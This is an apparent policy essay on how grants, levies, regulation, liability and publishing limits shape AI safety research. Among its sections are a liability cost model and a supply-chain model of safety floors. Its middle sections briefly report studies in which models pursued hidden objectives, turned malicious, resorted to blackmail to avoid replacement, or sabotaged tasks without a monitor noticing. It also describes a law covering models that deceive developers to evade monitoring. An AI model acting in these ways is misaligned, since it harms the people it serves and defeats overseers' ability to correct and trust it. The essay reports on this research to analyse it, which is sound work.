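The easiest remedy is to require academics to declare their company ties. Bosten and Kleinberg observe that the ACL doesn't require authors to state conflicts of interest, although the same authors have to do so in many journals. They propose adding a checkbox to the paper submission form. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want a shared database across journals, along with penalties for authors, reviewers and editors who hide a conflict. They found more than a thousand people on Meta's list of academics with grants or fellowships, but only 472 independent academic publications that acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap suggests that disclosure is incomplete, although some of those people may have published nothing with the money.

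Disclosure would help most if it covered free computing, special access to data and recent jobs as well as grants. It would also provide the records needed for a proper before-and-after study. But it wouldn't prevent industrial selection, because readers still couldn't see the work that companies chose not to fund.

A pooled fund separates the company that pays from the people who choose the research. The US Health Effects Institute has worked this way since 1980. It studies the health effects of air pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency and motor manufacturers have each traditionally paid about half of its core budget. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies, while another reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit the sponsors.

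The arrangement faced a difficult test in the 1990s, when two large studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths and industry groups demanded to see the data. The institute commissioned independent researchers to reanalyze it. In 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings, which supported stricter limits on pollution. Many companies did not want this result, but they found it harder to dismiss because they had helped pay for it.

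An AI version could copy the separate committees and the promise to publish. Access to evidence would be harder to copy, since scientists can measure the air outside a factory without asking its owner, but they need a company's help to study private chat logs or an unreleased model. AI companies also release new models every few months, so an institute that took five years to settle a dispute might report on products that were no longer in use. An AI institute would be best suited to questions that outlast particular models, such as whether long conversations with chatbots make people lonelier.

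A voluntary fund loses money if a contributor leaves. If OpenAI had withdrawn from the Alignment Project before the grants were awarded, the fund would have lost about a fifth of its money. A levy, or the surcharge on auditing fees that California is considering, would prevent this by making companies pay whether or not they liked the research. A 1 per cent levy on research and development spending would also have raised $438 million in 2024 from Meta alone, which spent $43.8 billion that year. By comparison, Bak-Coleman and colleagues put federal grants for research on misinformation at $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, or about $67 million a year.

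Companies might reclassify their spending to avoid a levy or pass the cost on to customers, and legislators could redirect the money. A levy would also let whoever ran the fund choose the topics, so a government that disliked research on bias could exclude it as easily as a company could. Separate committees like the Health Effects Institute's would be as useful against government pressure as against pressure from industry.

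## How regulation changes what companies research and publish

Most AI laws require companies to test their models, disclose the results or report accidents. These duties affect companies more directly than a levy, which would fund research chosen by someone else. They can lead a company to pay for research it would otherwise have neglected. But they can also discourage it from looking for dangers, because a record of what it found might lead to stricter rules or help someone sue it.

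### Three reasons to do safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, not work on correcting a system after its release. Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted the papers into 11 categories and predicted how the companies' interest in each would change.

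| Category | Papers | Share | Predicted interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements | 31 | 39% | Stays high |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% | Stays high |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour in unusual situations | 10 | 13% | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% | Stays high |
| Power-seeking: whether models try to gain resources or control | 3 | 4% | Rises somewhat |
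| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design: alternatives to today's methods of building AI | 2 | 3% | Stays low |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Rises somewhat |
| Model organisms: models deliberately built to misbehave | 1 | 1% | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety: risks when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% | Stays low |
| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% | Rises somewhat |

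Delaney and colleagues attribute these priorities to three incentives. Companies have a reason to prevent embarrassing failures because a good reputation helps them attract customers and staff. They may also need new methods to comply with regulation. Finally, safety research can make a product more useful. Training with human feedback is the clearest example, because it makes a model much better at doing what its user asks. It also leads to fewer offensive or illegal answers, so all three incentives favour it.

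Companies have weaker incentives to research multi-agent safety. If trading programs from four companies together cause a market crash, customers and regulators may not know which company to blame. Each company therefore has less to gain from preventing such a crash, even though it would benefit from agents that cooperate well.

The explanation is plausible, but Delaney and colleagues reached it by reasoning about each category, without interviewing the companies or measuring their incentives. They also left out the values of managers and staff. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, perhaps more because the subject interested its founders than because of commercial pressure. The count also misses some relevant work. DeepMind had already built tests of how AI agents cooperate, but its papers on them didn't meet the search criteria, in some cases because their titles lacked the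 right keywords.

### What the companies published next

The least successful prediction by Delaney and colleagues was that most companies would avoid research on model organisms because it frightens the public and earns no money, though they thought Anthropic might continue. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, without that access, failed. In June OpenAI published a study of models that became broadly malicious after it trained them to give bad advice in one narrow area.

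One reason may be that demonstrations of this kind seldom make one company look worse than its rivals. Also in June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional office scenarios, and models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or similar behaviour to avoid replacement or reach a goal. The study therefore gave customers little reason to leave Anthropic for a competitor. Revealing a flaw in only its own product would do a company much more commercial harm.

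The predicted growth in control research has begun. Anthropic researchers helped develop SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can sabotage its work without a second model detecting it. Multi-agent safety has also received more attention than Delaney and colleagues expected. In December 2025 Google DeepMind researchers argued that highly capable AI might first appear as a network of cooperating agents, and proposed ways to govern such a network. Safety by design still seems to depend mainly on outside money, such as the £59 million that a British government agency committed to its Safeguarded AI programme.

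These individual papers can show that a company entered a topic, but not how much of its effort went there. Measuring that would require repeating the count with the same 11 categories. The papers don't show that regulation caused the change. Models also became more capable over the same period, and misbehaviour that had been hypothetical in 2022 was easier to study by 2025.

### Research that rules call for

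Unlearning is the best example of a law creating demand for a technical method. The EU's data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased. A company can delete a record from a database in seconds, but removing its influence from a trained model might mean training the model again. Delaney and colleagues report that research on unlearning first gained momentum because of these privacy concerns. Researchers later adapted the idea to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's competition for new unlearning techniques attracted more than a thousand teams.

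A privacy rule therefore contributed to research on a danger its drafters probably never considered. How much it contributed is unknown, because companies also have commercial reasons to want a cheap way to remove data from a model.

The effect of regulation on interpretability research is less clear. Several governments have considered requiring companies to explain decisions that an AI system makes about people. A company that expects such a rule has a reason to learn how its models work before its competitors do. But lawmakers can't reasonably demand explanations that are still impossible, so a company that makes them possible may make the rule more likely. Delaney and colleagues suggest that some firms could hesitate to do interpretability research for this reason.

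Technical limits can restrain lawmakers. China's draft rules of 2023 required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version dropped this requirement, probably because no company could have met it. If researchers found a reliable way to stop models from inventing facts, governments could bring the requirement back. Companies would probably welcome the discovery anyway, since accurate models are easier to sell. Fear of new rules is a stronger deterrent to research with little commercial value.

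Rules that require companies to test their models also affect who designs the tests. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies may want to develop their own evaluations to influence what regulators later accept. This can be useful because company staff know technical details that outsiders don't. It also lets a company design a test that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. A testing requirement therefore creates demand for tests, including poor ones, unless someone independent checks their quality.

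### The price of knowing

Legal liability may be the strongest reason for a company to avoid safety research. Delaney and colleagues, citing legal scholarship from 1998, point out that a company is more likely to be found negligent if it demonstrably knew its product might be unsafe. A study of model organisms could provide evidence of that knowledge.

Suppose a company believes its new chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of containing a dangerous flaw. A test costs $1 million and will reveal any such flaw. If the company releases a flawed chatbot without testing it, it expects to pay $30 million in damages. If its records show that it knew about the flaw, it expects to pay $90 million. These figures are invented.

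| Expected cost, in $ million | Repair costs $10 million | Repair costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Test and repair any flaw | 2 | 6 |
| Don't test, if courts excuse ignorance | 3 | 3 |
| Don't test, if courts treat ignorance like knowledge | 9 | 9 |

A company tests for flaws that are cheap to repair whether or not courts accept ignorance as a defense, but it tests for flaws that are expensive to repair only if courts reject that defense. A lenient court would therefore discourage research on the flaws that are hardest to fix, which may include some of the most serious. The calculation assumes that the company is interested only in profit, so it counts harm to users only where that harm leads to damages.

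A company's own safety research can increase the damages it has to pay in court. Punitive damages usually require proof that the company consciously ignored a risk, and internal research can provide that proof. In the litigation over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire after a collision, the plaintiffs used Ford's crash tests to show that it knew about the danger. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in 1978, although the judge reduced this to $3.5 million.

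The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the incentive to avoid safety research in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue a chemical manufacturer normally have to prove that its product made them ill. If the manufacturer has done no long-term research, the evidence may not exist, which protects it even from a court willing to punish it. Wagner proposed reversing the burden of proof for manufacturers that fail to do basic safety tests. Her argument applies well to chatbots and loneliness, because only the company has the usage logs.

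A recent dispute at Meta concerns the same incentive. In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that current and former employees had told Congress that Meta's lawyers shaped or blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality, partly to limit the company's legal exposure. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since 2022. That number doesn't disprove the allegation, since a company could approve many harmless studies and block a few damaging ones. But the employees' account is still only an allegation, and it concerns social products rather than AI models.

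### Why ignorance is a poor defence

Failing to look for dangers doesn't always protect a company in court, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known as well as what the company actually knew. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an asbestos case from 1973, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. An AI company that skipped a safety test its competitors routinely run would be in a weak position under that standard.

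Companies gain even less from ignorance under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer may escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but what the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. If a company withholds evidence that a court orders it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective.

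Because this defence depends on general scientific knowledge, a published study of a new flaw could remove it for the whole industry. Companies would therefore have less reason to avoid research but might still prefer that nobody publish it.

Companies also reveal more damaging information than would be expected from the argument about legal risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed themselves. But some disclosures are less voluntary than they look. OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A company that expects an incident to become public anyway can disclose it first to give its own account.

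Investors also give companies a reason to disclose risks. According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, almost a third of the document that Anthropic filed before its planned public share sale concerned risks, including those its models could pose. American securities law lets shareholders sue if a company leaves out a risk that matters to them, so for a company about to raise billions of dollars, hiding a known danger can be more expensive than admitting it. But such filings often describe risks in general terms, and they don't have to include the experiments behind the warnings.

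Disclosure may also have led to stricter rules, as companies fear it will. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that recent break-ins by AI agents raised concern about safety and helped prompt a wave of state laws. Those were real incidents with victims, and laboratory findings may be less likely to lead to new rules. Anthropic's published experiments on deceptive models, for example, haven't led to any rule that applies only to Anthropic.

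The legal risk is real, but it is probably greatest for studies that examine a single company's product and find harm to users that the company can't easily fix. Research on chatbots and loneliness fits this description much better than research on model organisms does.

### What companies now have to do

The main American laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI concentrate on very large harms. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law regulating the most advanced models. CBS News reports that the law is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants would not meet that threshold, however many people it affected.

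| Rule | Main duties on testing and disclosure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Evaluate large-scale risks, report to the Commission before release, monitor the model afterwards | Companies choose whether to sign, but the AI Act's own duties apply to all |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments; report serious incidents within 15 days | Yes, since January 2026 |
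| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo a safety audit every year | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

The EU code comes closest to requiring research. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks for each of their most capable models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The evaluations must be state of the art, so a company has to keep improving its methods or pay someone else to do so. It must also collect information after release, which could require studies of how people use the model.

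California's SB 53 gives companies more choice. A large developer has to publish its approach to assessing catastrophic risks and summarise the results when it releases a new model, but the law doesn't prescribe particular tests. About every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. A company with a weak approach can comply by describing it accurately and following it. Publishing these approaches may still improve research, because experts can criticise them and competitors can copy the good ones.

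SB 53 also deals sensibly with research on deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A company can therefore build a deceptive model for an experiment without having to report each successful experiment as an incident. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, which reduces the damage to a company's reputation but prevents other researchers from studying the full reports.

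Illinois adds an outside audit, which could show that a company relies on an outdated test or has ignored a worrying result. A published framework might not reveal either problem. Demand for auditing methods may grow before 2028, because someone has to decide what a competent audit includes. Crowell & Moring also mention new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

Congress could still change these duties. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a revised outline from November would instead let more protective state laws stand. Until this is settled, a company has less reason to start a three-year research project to satisfy an Illinois auditor, because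 it can't recover the money if the law disappears, whereas it can dismiss staff hired to write reports.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor assess them, and an independent board committee receive the reports. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

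The accord goes further than the state laws in some respects. California doesn't require an outside auditor, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028. The signatories agreed in December to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

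The accord is much weaker on quality and disclosure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't set a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The reports go to the company's board, so a university researcher may never learn which tests a model failed. A company that misses a deadline faces no fine under the accord, though breaking a public promise can sometimes count as deception under American consumer law.

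Even a private audit report could change a company's behaviour, because a director who has read its warning can't later claim to have been unaware of the danger. This makes it riskier for the board to ignore a problem, but it also gives managers a reason to choose an undemanding auditor or give the auditor a narrow set of questions. The invented company in the table above would face the same choice about an audit as it does about the test.

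The signatories plan to meet regularly to set common standards, which could help them share the cost of research that none wants to pay for alone. Competition law may limit this cooperation. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Delaney and colleagues had already identified competition law as an obstacle to multi-agent safety research, since testing how different companies' agents interact may require competitors to work together.

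### Research or paperwork

There is little evidence yet that any of these duties has changed what companies study, partly because some of the duties haven't taken effect. A research project that began in response to the EU code also might not have produced a paper yet.

Another difficulty is that the rules often describe what the leading companies already did. Delaney and colleagues cite the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published by mid-2024, before California passed SB 53 and the EU finished its code. If one of these companies now publishes a framework, the law may have changed only its format. The law's effect would be clearer at companies that had no framework.

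Harmful manipulation is the most promising place to look for evidence that regulation influences companies' safety work. It was not a standard part of the companies' safety policies, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the main categories of its own policy in April 2025. The EU code, published that July, listed manipulation as one of four risks that companies must address. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety policy. The code may have prompted this change, but DeepMind was already studying manipulation and said the change built on that research, so it might have made the change anyway.

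A better test would compare manipulation with a harm that the code doesn't require companies to assess, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If companies that signed the safety chapter began publishing new experiments on manipulation after July 2025, while their work on dependence stayed the same, the code would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to separate new methods from longer reports about old ones, for example by checking whether a company recruited human participants, built a new test or changed a model because of the results.

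The test would also show that a rule can succeed while covering only a narrow set of harms. The code covers manipulation that distorts the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. A company could study election propaganda thoroughly and comply without examining whether its chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking all night.

### Research that companies hold back

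Companies have some good reasons for withholding research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model against attacks can help attackers, and that safety methods sometimes make models more capable, so publishing them would benefit competitors or foreign governments. Writing a paper also takes time, and the employer may prefer that the researcher work on the next model.

The most detailed allegations concern Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former researchers, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The reported changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The EU code normally lets a company delay an outside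 evaluator's findings by 30 business days, about a quarter as long.

An embargo that protects a valuable technique is ordinary commercial secrecy, but Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises two more troubling claims from the same report. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second claim is surprising, since a company would seem to benefit from publishing a rival's flaws. According to the Financial Times, the concern was that publication would look like a hostile act in a dispute between the companies. If companies avoid publishing each other's flaws, their users lose a useful source of warnings.

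DeepMind told the newspaper that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to research. A person close to DeepMind said it doesn't block papers on security flaws and gives the affected company time to fix a flaw before publication. These replies contradict the claim about OpenAI's models more directly than the claim about Google's. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the unpublished papers.

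OpenAI has had similar disputes. Miles Brundage, who led its team on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024. He said that it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, and that he had helped write OpenAI's limits, but that they had become too restrictive for him. Fortune (2024) connected his departure with an earlier quarrel over a paper by Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre while serving on OpenAI's board. The paper implicitly criticised OpenAI, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, rebuked her. The New York Times reported that he considered the paper dangerous partly because federal regulators were investigating the company. This is a rare case of a company's leader apparently linking a safety publication to the risk of regulation, though the paper concerned policy and contained no hidden experimental results.

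Restricting publication can lead researchers to leave a company. Fortune (2026) reports data from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, on researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki observed that DeepMind had trouble keeping staff while the tighter rules were in place, and that the rules may have been partly responsible. DeepMind did not respond when Fortune asked for comment on Zeki's findings. The timing alone is weak evidence because competitors were also offering very high salaries. It is consistent, however, with the earlier findings that many scientists want compensation for giving up publication.

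The new disclosure laws would rarely make this kind of research public. SB 53 requires a summary of a company's assessments of catastrophic risk, which would not cover a paper showing that Google's model makes more mistakes than OpenAI's. The law also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it gives no similar protection to a researcher who wants to publish a study of an ordinary flaw after a manager has refused permission.

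## How the same rule acts on a firm and on a university

A university researcher rarely needs a manager's permission to publish, but may still decide that releasing a model isn't worth the legal trouble. A firm with a similar model is more likely to release it and treat any legal costs as a business expense. Their decisions can differ even if both face the same rule and the same chance of a penalty, because the release is worth far more to the firm.

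### Comply, breach or withhold

A developer whose new model falls under a rule has three options: comply and release the model, release it without complying, or keep it private. Let *V* be the value of the release to the developer, *C* the compliance cost, *q* the chance of a fine for not complying, and *F* the amount of the fine.

- Comply: *V* − *C*
- Breach: *V* − *qF*
- Withhold: 0

Compared with a free release, complying costs *C*, breaching costs *qF* on average, and withholding costs all of *V*. A developer who cares only about these sums will choose the option that costs least.

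Suppose a release is worth €50 million to a firm, compliance costs €2 million, and the fine is €15 million. For a university laboratory, the release is worth €0.1 million, mostly in scientific credit, compliance costs €0.3 million, and the fine is €1 million. These figures are invented. The table gives the value of each option in millions of euros.

| Chance of a penalty, *q* | Firm complies | Firm breaches | Firm's choice | Laboratory complies | Laboratory breaches | Laboratory's choice |
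|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 49.25 | Breach | −0.2 | 0.05 | Breach |
| 12% | 48 | 48.2 | Breach | −0.2 | −0.02 | Withhold |
| 20% | 48 | 47 | Comply | −0.2 | −0.1 | Withhold |

The firm complies once *q* exceeds about 13 per cent, which is €2 million divided by €15 million. The laboratory never complies, because compliance costs three times what the release is worth. It releases the model in breach of the rule while *q* is below 10 per cent and withholds it above that. Raising *q* from 5 to 12 per cent therefore stops the laboratory from publishing but has no effect on the firm. At 20 per cent the firm complies, but the laboratory still doesn't publish.

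Stronger enforcement can't make this laboratory comply, but a lower compliance cost can. If a standard form and a helpful university office reduced *C* to €0.05 million, the laboratory would comply whenever *q* was above 5 per cent. Some enforcement would still be necessary, because if *q* were 2 per cent, the laboratory would do better to breach the rule even at this lower cost.

Withholding a dangerous model is a good result, but withholding a harmless one deprives other people of benefits that the laboratory doesn't count. Suppose other researchers would gain €2 million from using a harmless model. Releasing it lawfully would create €2.1 million of value for a compliance cost of €0.3 million, but the laboratory would still withhold it because it receives only €0.1 million of that value. A firm can charge its users, so it takes more of their gain into account when deciding whether to release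 a model.

### What fines can do

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker made the expected penalty, *qF*, central to the study of deterrence. In his analysis, doubling the fine deters a breach about as well as doubling the chance of a penalty. Governments may prefer higher fines because inspections cost money. In the example, if both fines doubled, the firm would comply once the chance of a penalty reached about 7 per cent instead of 13, and the laboratory would withhold at 5 per cent instead of 10.

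A fine can't enforce a rule that costs more to follow than the maximum penalty. If compliance cost the firm €20 million, it would rather pay the €15 million fine, even if a penalty were certain. The largest AI companies face much higher limits because the AI Act ties the maximum fine to turnover. A regulator that can also order a firm to withdraw its model has a stronger threat. If the firm lost the whole €50 million as well as the fine, it would comply once *q* passed about 3 per cent.

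Developers act on their own estimate of the chance of a penalty, which may be far from the true chance. If the true chance is 1 per cent but cautious university lawyers treat it as 15 per cent, the laboratory will withhold a model it could have released at little risk. A large firm that deals with the regulator every month can probably make a better estimate.

The actual chance of being caught may also differ between a university laboratory and a firm. A laboratory that breaks a rule by publishing has put the evidence online, where anyone can download it, while a firm that skips a risk assessment leaves a gap in its private files. An inspector with little time could therefore find the laboratory's breach first, though it matters less.

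The example omits ethics. With no chance of a penalty, everyone in it would break the rule, whereas many people obey laws because they think they should. It also omits reputation. If exposure would cost the firm €35 million in lost customers on top of the fine, the firm would comply once the chance of a penalty reached 4 per cent. University policy can have the opposite effect on research. If a university forbids any breach, its laboratory can only comply or withhold, so the laboratory withholds even if nobody enforces the law.

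Real laboratories can also choose something between full release and secrecy, such as publishing the paper without the model or sharing the model only with named researchers. The laboratory still gets some of the credit, but fewer people can check the results.

Finally, the example treats the value of a release as fixed, but it often depends on what suppliers and rivals do. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of such cases. These models show what would follow from stated assumptions, and none of them measures what real companies did.

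### Safety floors in a supply chain

Many AI products are made by two companies in turn. A general developer trains a large model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as screening job applicants. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines which of the two a government should regulate. The rule in the paper's model is a safety floor, a minimum level of safety a regulated company must reach.

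The developer moves first and brings the product's safety to a level *x*. The specialist then raises it to *y*. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue in proportions they agree in advance. In the simplest case, revenue equals *y* and each company gets half, so their profits are:

developer: *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Each company earns half a unit of revenue from another unit of safety, so without a rule each adds only 0.25, the point beyond which the extra cost exceeds the extra revenue. The table compares this with two kinds of regulation, keeping the equal split throughout.

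| | No floor | Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.49 on the specialist slightly lowers the product's safety, which reached 0.50 without the floor. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist then does all the work and earns almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues call this drop in safety backfiring. With an equal split, their formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. Floors above 0.5 raise safety.

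In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the example, the companies also renegotiate how they share revenue once they know the rule. The specialist's share falls to about 12 per cent and its profit to zero, but safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as each company gets part of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire however they share it.

The last column of the table shows the opposite result. Both companies do more work, but both earn more because buyers pay for the safer product. They couldn't reach this outcome through promises alone. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist could raise its own profit from 0.25 to about 0.31 by investing only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to about 0.13. A developer who foresees this won't invest 0.5. The two floors make each company's promise believable, which may be one reason companies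 sometimes ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 simulated games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors again backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist, and the rules that helped both companies imposed roughly equal demands on them.

The model depends heavily on buyers who pay for safety. Buyers may pay for a chatbot that invents fewer facts, because they suffer from its mistakes. But an employer who buys a hiring tool may pay nothing extra for fair treatment of older applicants. In that case neither company would invest in fairness without a rule, and a weak floor couldn't backfire because there would be no voluntary investment to lose. Laufer and colleagues also assume that companies either meet the floor or abandon the product, so the model leaves out firms that break a rule and risk a fine.

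### Audits, fines and subsidies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies that use the model in their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or customers. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

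The developer earns access fees and pays for running the model and for its own safety training. Each agency earns money from sales and pays for production, accidents, access and any further safety training. The developer invests first, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much training to add and finally compete for customers.

Each agency has a target level of safety, beyond which more training costs more than it saves. Suppose the target is 100 units and the developer's training is worth 60 to the agency, so the agency adds 40. If the developer's training were worth 80, the agency would add only 20, and the total would still be 100. The developer's extra work therefore replaces some of the agency's work but never lowers the total.

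Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each takes customers from its rivals when its own costs fall. The developer, however, may invest too little. Suppose better training would cost it €6 million and save ten agencies €1 million each. If the developer could recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it would earn €5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. The industry misses out on a net gain of €4 million, even though the agencies would have been willing to pay for the training together.

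| Measure | Effect on safety investment | Effect on companies | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level, checked by audits | Rises or stays the same | Strict levels reduce profits | Administration |
| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Profits fall | Little |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises | Profits rise | The subsidy |

A moderate minimum level for the developer can help the whole industry by offsetting its tendency to invest too little. A very strict level could make the developer leave the market or the agencies stop using AI. A subsidy avoids this. If the agencies already do some training, subsidising them raises the total amount of training, but if they rely entirely on the developer, the developer should get the money. In the example of the ten agencies, a subsidy of just over €1 million would get the developer to do the training, and the government could recover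 it by taxing companies that benefit.

Tsoy also considers making the developer legally responsible for accidents. If the law only moves some of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, safety doesn't change, because the developer passes the cost on in its fees. Adding new liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If many accidents are unavoidable, new liability may mainly make the business less profitable, which can reduce investment.

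Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect and attributes the difference to the simpler way that Laufer and colleagues represent costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests before negotiating its fee, so it can charge for work that saves the agencies money, even when a floor sets the level they must reach. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies settle their shares first, so the developer gains nothing by making the specialist's work cheaper. Real developers usually train a model before they set its price, which is closer to Tsoy's order, but they offer many customers a list price instead of negotiating with each one, so a small specialist may still be at risk.

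Tsoy assumes that the companies are similar, that AI doesn't drive any of them out of business and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. He also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. His results therefore apply better to a travel chatbot that gives bad advice than to a model that helps someone build a weapon.

### A university in the supply chain

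Universities can be specialists too, but they aren't rewarded in the way either model assumes. Suppose a laboratory adapts the general developer's model and publishes the result for credit worth 0.1, in the units used by Laufer and colleagues, no matter how safe the result is. Without a rule, the laboratory adds no safety and publishes at the developer's safety level of 0.25.

A weak floor of 0.49 now applies to every specialist. The developer's commercial customers have to meet it, so the developer reduces its own investment to zero, and the commercial product becomes slightly less safe. The laboratory would have to add all 0.49 itself, at a cost of 0.49², or about 0.24. That is more than the credit is worth, so the laboratory withholds the model. If the developer had continued to provide 0.25, the laboratory could have met the same floor for about 0.06 and would have published.

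The developer also has less reason to keep a university's research going. In the original model, both companies earn nothing if the specialist gives up, so the developer has to leave the specialist just enough profit to continue. A laboratory that publishes for free brings in no revenue, so the developer loses nothing when it stops.

A similar problem arises in Tsoy's model for a different reason. The number of accidents grows with use, so a laboratory whose chatbot has 50 users has little reason to invest in preventing them. Suppose the laboratory's target is 20 units and the travel agency's is 100. The developer's training provides 60 units to both, so the agency adds 40 and the laboratory adds none. A floor of 90 doesn't affect the agency, but the laboratory has to add 30 units or withhold its chatbot.

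If the government instead required the developer to provide 90 units, the laboratory could publish without extra training and the agency would add only 10. Duties on the original developer are therefore easier for universities that adapt other people's models, but they could be much harder for a university that trains a large open model itself. A company can recover some of the cost through access fees, but a university that gives its model away cannot, so it would need an exemption or a subsidy.

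These examples extend the models beyond what their authors tested. They also assume that academics receive no extra credit for safety. If other researchers cited a safer AI model more often, or a journal required certain tests, the laboratory would behave a little more like a company whose buyers pay for safety.

### Races between firms

In a race to build the most capable AI, one company's caution can benefit its competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, including those that didn't cause it.

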